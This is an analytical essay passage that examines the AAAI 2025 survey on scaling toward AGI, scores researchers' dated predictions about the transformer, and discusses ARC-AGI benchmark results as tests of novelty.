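In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its community. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Critics of the transformer often cite this figure and overstate how much it supports them.

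AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. Roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. People at frontier labs could therefore have made up only a small part of the sample. This limits the influence of those labs' interests on the result, but it also leaves out many of the people with direct experience of the largest models.

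Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report, gives 36 per cent for its own theme and warns that these people selected themselves. If the AGI theme drew between 31 and 55 per cent, the 76 per cent figure is based on answers from 147 to 261 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five to seven points, but that margin does not apply to a self-selected sample.

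Press reports made the findings sound stronger. Live Science changed "current AI approaches" to "large language models" and implied that all 475 respondents had answered. It also said 79 per cent of respondents thought perceptions of AI didn't match reality, but only 36 per cent had answered that question, so the figure represents about 135 people.

The wording of the AAAI question matters most, because it was about scaling alone. Hassabis or Kaiser could answer "unlikely" while still believing that transformers will be enough once developers add new training methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether scaling will keep producing gains from whether those gains would ever amount to general intelligence. The AAAI result addresses only the second question. Even the optimistic camp in that analysis expects "incremental architectural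 improvements along the way", so people who favor scaling may still expect the transformer to change.

In the survey's theme on reasoning, 62 per cent of respondents estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic instead of learned connections. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* similarly reports that the vast majority of members thought neural networks alone would not be enough. If they are right, replacing attention with another kind of neural layer won't help much. The survey therefore supports Russell's view more than Jones's.

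AAAI conducted the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The first reasoning models appeared during that time, so respondents had seen little of what the new training method could do. Some might answer differently now.

### Which predictions came true?

Most statements in this debate don't include a date or a test. The table gives scores for some that do, or that at least describe something other people can check.

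| Date | Who | Claim | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Marcus | Deep learning is nearing a wall | GPT-3, GPT-4 and reasoning models followed | Wrong so far |
| March 2024 | Uszkoreit | Reasoning is the next step | OpenAI released o1 six months later | Right |
| March 2024 | Unnamed panel speaker | The field will end up with a hybrid | Several leading open models are hybrids | Mostly right |
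| March 2024 | Jones | Only a clearly better design can displace the transformer | Hybrids spread with a moderate advantage | Depends on whether a hybrid counts |
| Late 2024 | Shazeer | Letting models think harder will bring "an explosion" | Reasoning models improved quickly | Right |
| Spring 2025 | Some AAAI respondents | Scores have levelled off and GPT-5 has failed to appear | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores rose | Wrong |
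| November 2025 | Sutskever | A machine that learns like a person is 5 to 20 years away | | Open until 2030 to 2045 |
| January 2026 | Tworek | AGI will probably arrive by 2029 | | Open |

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus said he had anticipated the wall as early as 2012 and that other leading figures, including Chollet, had begun to imply something similar. Predictions of an imminent plateau have done badly ever since. That record is a reason to discount the next one, but it is little evidence about whether a more distant limit exists.

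The transformer's inventors predicted near-term engineering well, as the research on feedback would suggest. But Uszkoreit's success is less impressive than it looks, because Kaiser, who was on the same stage, worked on o1, and it is easier to predict what colleagues are already building than to predict a discovery.

Russell was partly right that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since GPT-4, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than from larger models. But he also thought the companies had made a mistake they couldn't admit, and that view is harder to defend because the models have improved since then.

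Several famous claims are too vague or hypothetical to test. Gomez's view that the world needs something better is a wish rather than a prediction. LeCun's claim is about "just scaling" language models, but leading laboratories now also use reinforcement learning and tools, so his claim may never be tested. Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but he did not say how far. According to Afifi-Sabet, Chollet said in the 2024 podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. We can't check this because we don't know how research would have progressed if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

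The optimists' predictions are just as hard to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AGI "could come as early as 2026". If it doesn't arrive that year, he still won't have been wrong, because he said only that it could. Hassabis' statement in May 2026 that AGI is possible within five years is hard to test for the same reason. People may also disagree about what counts as AGI. Vinyals said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, so two people could look at the same system in 2029 and disagree about whether Tworek was right.

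*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a bolder version of the critics' case, in which AI systems built on current architectures can't invent the architectures needed for AGI. This is a better claim because a single event could refute it. Such a system would have to invent an architecture that clearly beats the transformer at equal computation, without people supplying the main idea.

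#### Chollet's test of novelty

Chollet's claim about new problems is easier to test, because he designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks for that purpose. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 per cent on this version for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the harder ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, leading language models solved only a few per cent of its tasks. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77 per cent on it.

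ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

Scores on such games also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages which information stays in the model's context. A better harness can raise a score without changing the model, so results are comparable only when every model uses the same harness.

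Afifi-Sabet writes that no language model has come close to succeeding on Chollet's benchmark, but that is hard to reconcile with a score of 98 per cent on the first version. The scores are also real evidence against Chollet's position, since he chose the tests and models went from 0.5 to 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in about four months. He can reply that developers can train on similar games once they know the format, and that a system that reasons at length is different from the language models he criticised in 2024. Anthropic also publishes little about Claude's architecture, so outsiders can't credit the result to the transformer alone.

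LeCun faces a similar problem. In May 2026 he argued that current language models aren't intelligent, because people show intelligence when they solve new problems without prior training. The Decoder reports his paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." A game without instructions is a reasonable test of that. If he disagrees, he could name another test and the score that would change his mind.
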